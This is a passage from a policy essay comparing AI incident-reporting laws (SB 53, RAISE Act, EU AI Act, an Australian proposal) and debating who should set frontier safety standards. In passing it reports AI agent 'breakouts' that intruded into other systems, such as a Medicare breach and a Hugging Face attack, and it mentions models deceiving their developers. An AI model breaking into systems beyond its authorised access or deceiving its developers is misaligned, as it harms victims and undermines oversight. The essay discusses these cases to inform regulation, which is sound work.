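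Legislators have been reluctant to require such audits. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the provision was removed before the bill passed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House instead secured voluntary commitments from six firms in September to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". California returned to the subject in November with proposals for independent monitors inside AI laboratories.

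A certificate is effective only if losing it has consequences. C2PA can remove a tool from its trust list. No equivalent exists for AI developers, though a government could refuse to buy from uncertified ones.

Reuters found no broad US legal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Existing and forthcoming rules differ mainly in what triggers them.

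| Rule | What triggers it | Time limit | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of incident, three of which require death, injury or catastrophic damage | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" involving the most capable models | Without undue delay | In force |
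| White House statement of 9 October | Any incident involving a company's models | Immediately | "Not optional", but with no stated penalty |
| Australian proposal | Misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, among others | Not yet set | The government has agreed to consider it |

Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the state laws' definition of an incident. The Medicare breach killed or injured nobody and fell far short of California's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind of incident needs no victim, but it covers a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, not a model breaking into someone else's website. New York's shorter deadline would therefore have made no difference to Australia.

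The EU has gone furthest in practice. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The Act's definition may still not cover the attack, because the Commission's view that cybersecurity breaches count is in non-binding guidance. In Australia, Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government accepted it in full, along with 17 others, but did not release the review's findings.

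Judging by Global Privacy Control, a law with a broad definition would do more than any of the other four forms. But many sites still seem to ignore that signal, even though anyone can check by visiting them. An agency can't see an intrusion that the developer hides and the victim misses, so it would depend on insiders to report one. SB 53 protects employees who report violations of the law or dangers of catastrophe. It also lets members of the public report critical incidents, although the state must review developers' reports and can choose whether to review the public's.

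Lawmakers could also reduce the legal risk of reporting failures honestly. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, published by the software company Emergent, says the White House task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for firms that report critical incidents. If so, the government is offering developers protection in exchange for information. That may help people learn about failures, but it could leave victims who want compensation worse off.

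### Small expert groups or broad participation

Some people want small groups of specialists who concentrate on catastrophic risk to write frontier safety standards. Their best argument is that these questions need knowledge that few people have and that should not always be public. A consumer organisation can't say much about which biology test shows that a model would help a novice make a pathogen, and publishing the test could be dangerous. Broad groups are also slow, as the Do Not Track group was, and broad reviews like Grover's can leave engineers unsure where to start.

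This argument assumes that the specialists are independent. A small group is easier to fill with good people, but it is also easier for outside interests to capture. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" make policy for the public. Neither CAISI, which has an informal line to the White House, nor the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are companies, fits that description well.

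Others want wider participation and attention to harms that are already happening. They can point out that the narrow approach missed this year's incidents. Lawmakers in three states wrote or copied a definition aimed at catastrophe, and it clearly covers none of the known breakouts. Someone from a hospital or a police force would probably have asked early on who should call whom when an agent turns up in their systems. Wider participation also brings in local knowledge that weapons experts lack. C2PA's task force, for example, rated exclusion above surveillance after consulting people in several regions.

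The two sides disagree less about agents than about other harms. A small intrusion by an agent harms its victim and is also evidence of how a larger loss of control might begin, so both sides should want the 72-hour rule with a broad definition. Discrimination is a harder case because it affects many people now but gives little warning of a catastrophe, and a single group would have to divide its time between discrimination and tests for biological weapons. The EU's code of practice put such tests first and dropped discrimination from the compulsory list.

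It would therefore make sense for specialists to set the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, partly in private, while a broader group with real access decides what counts as an incident, who must be told and what the victim is owed. The specialists would probably get most of the money and attention, so the broader group would need a power of its own, such as the right to a written answer before a company's framework takes effect.

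California has an early opportunity to try something like this but has set it up narrowly. By 1 January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, considering input from stakeholders "including academics, industry, the open-source community, and governmental entities". The list doesn't mention civil society or people harmed by AI, though the word "including" allows the department to consider their input too. The department isn't required to review the definition of a critical safety incident.
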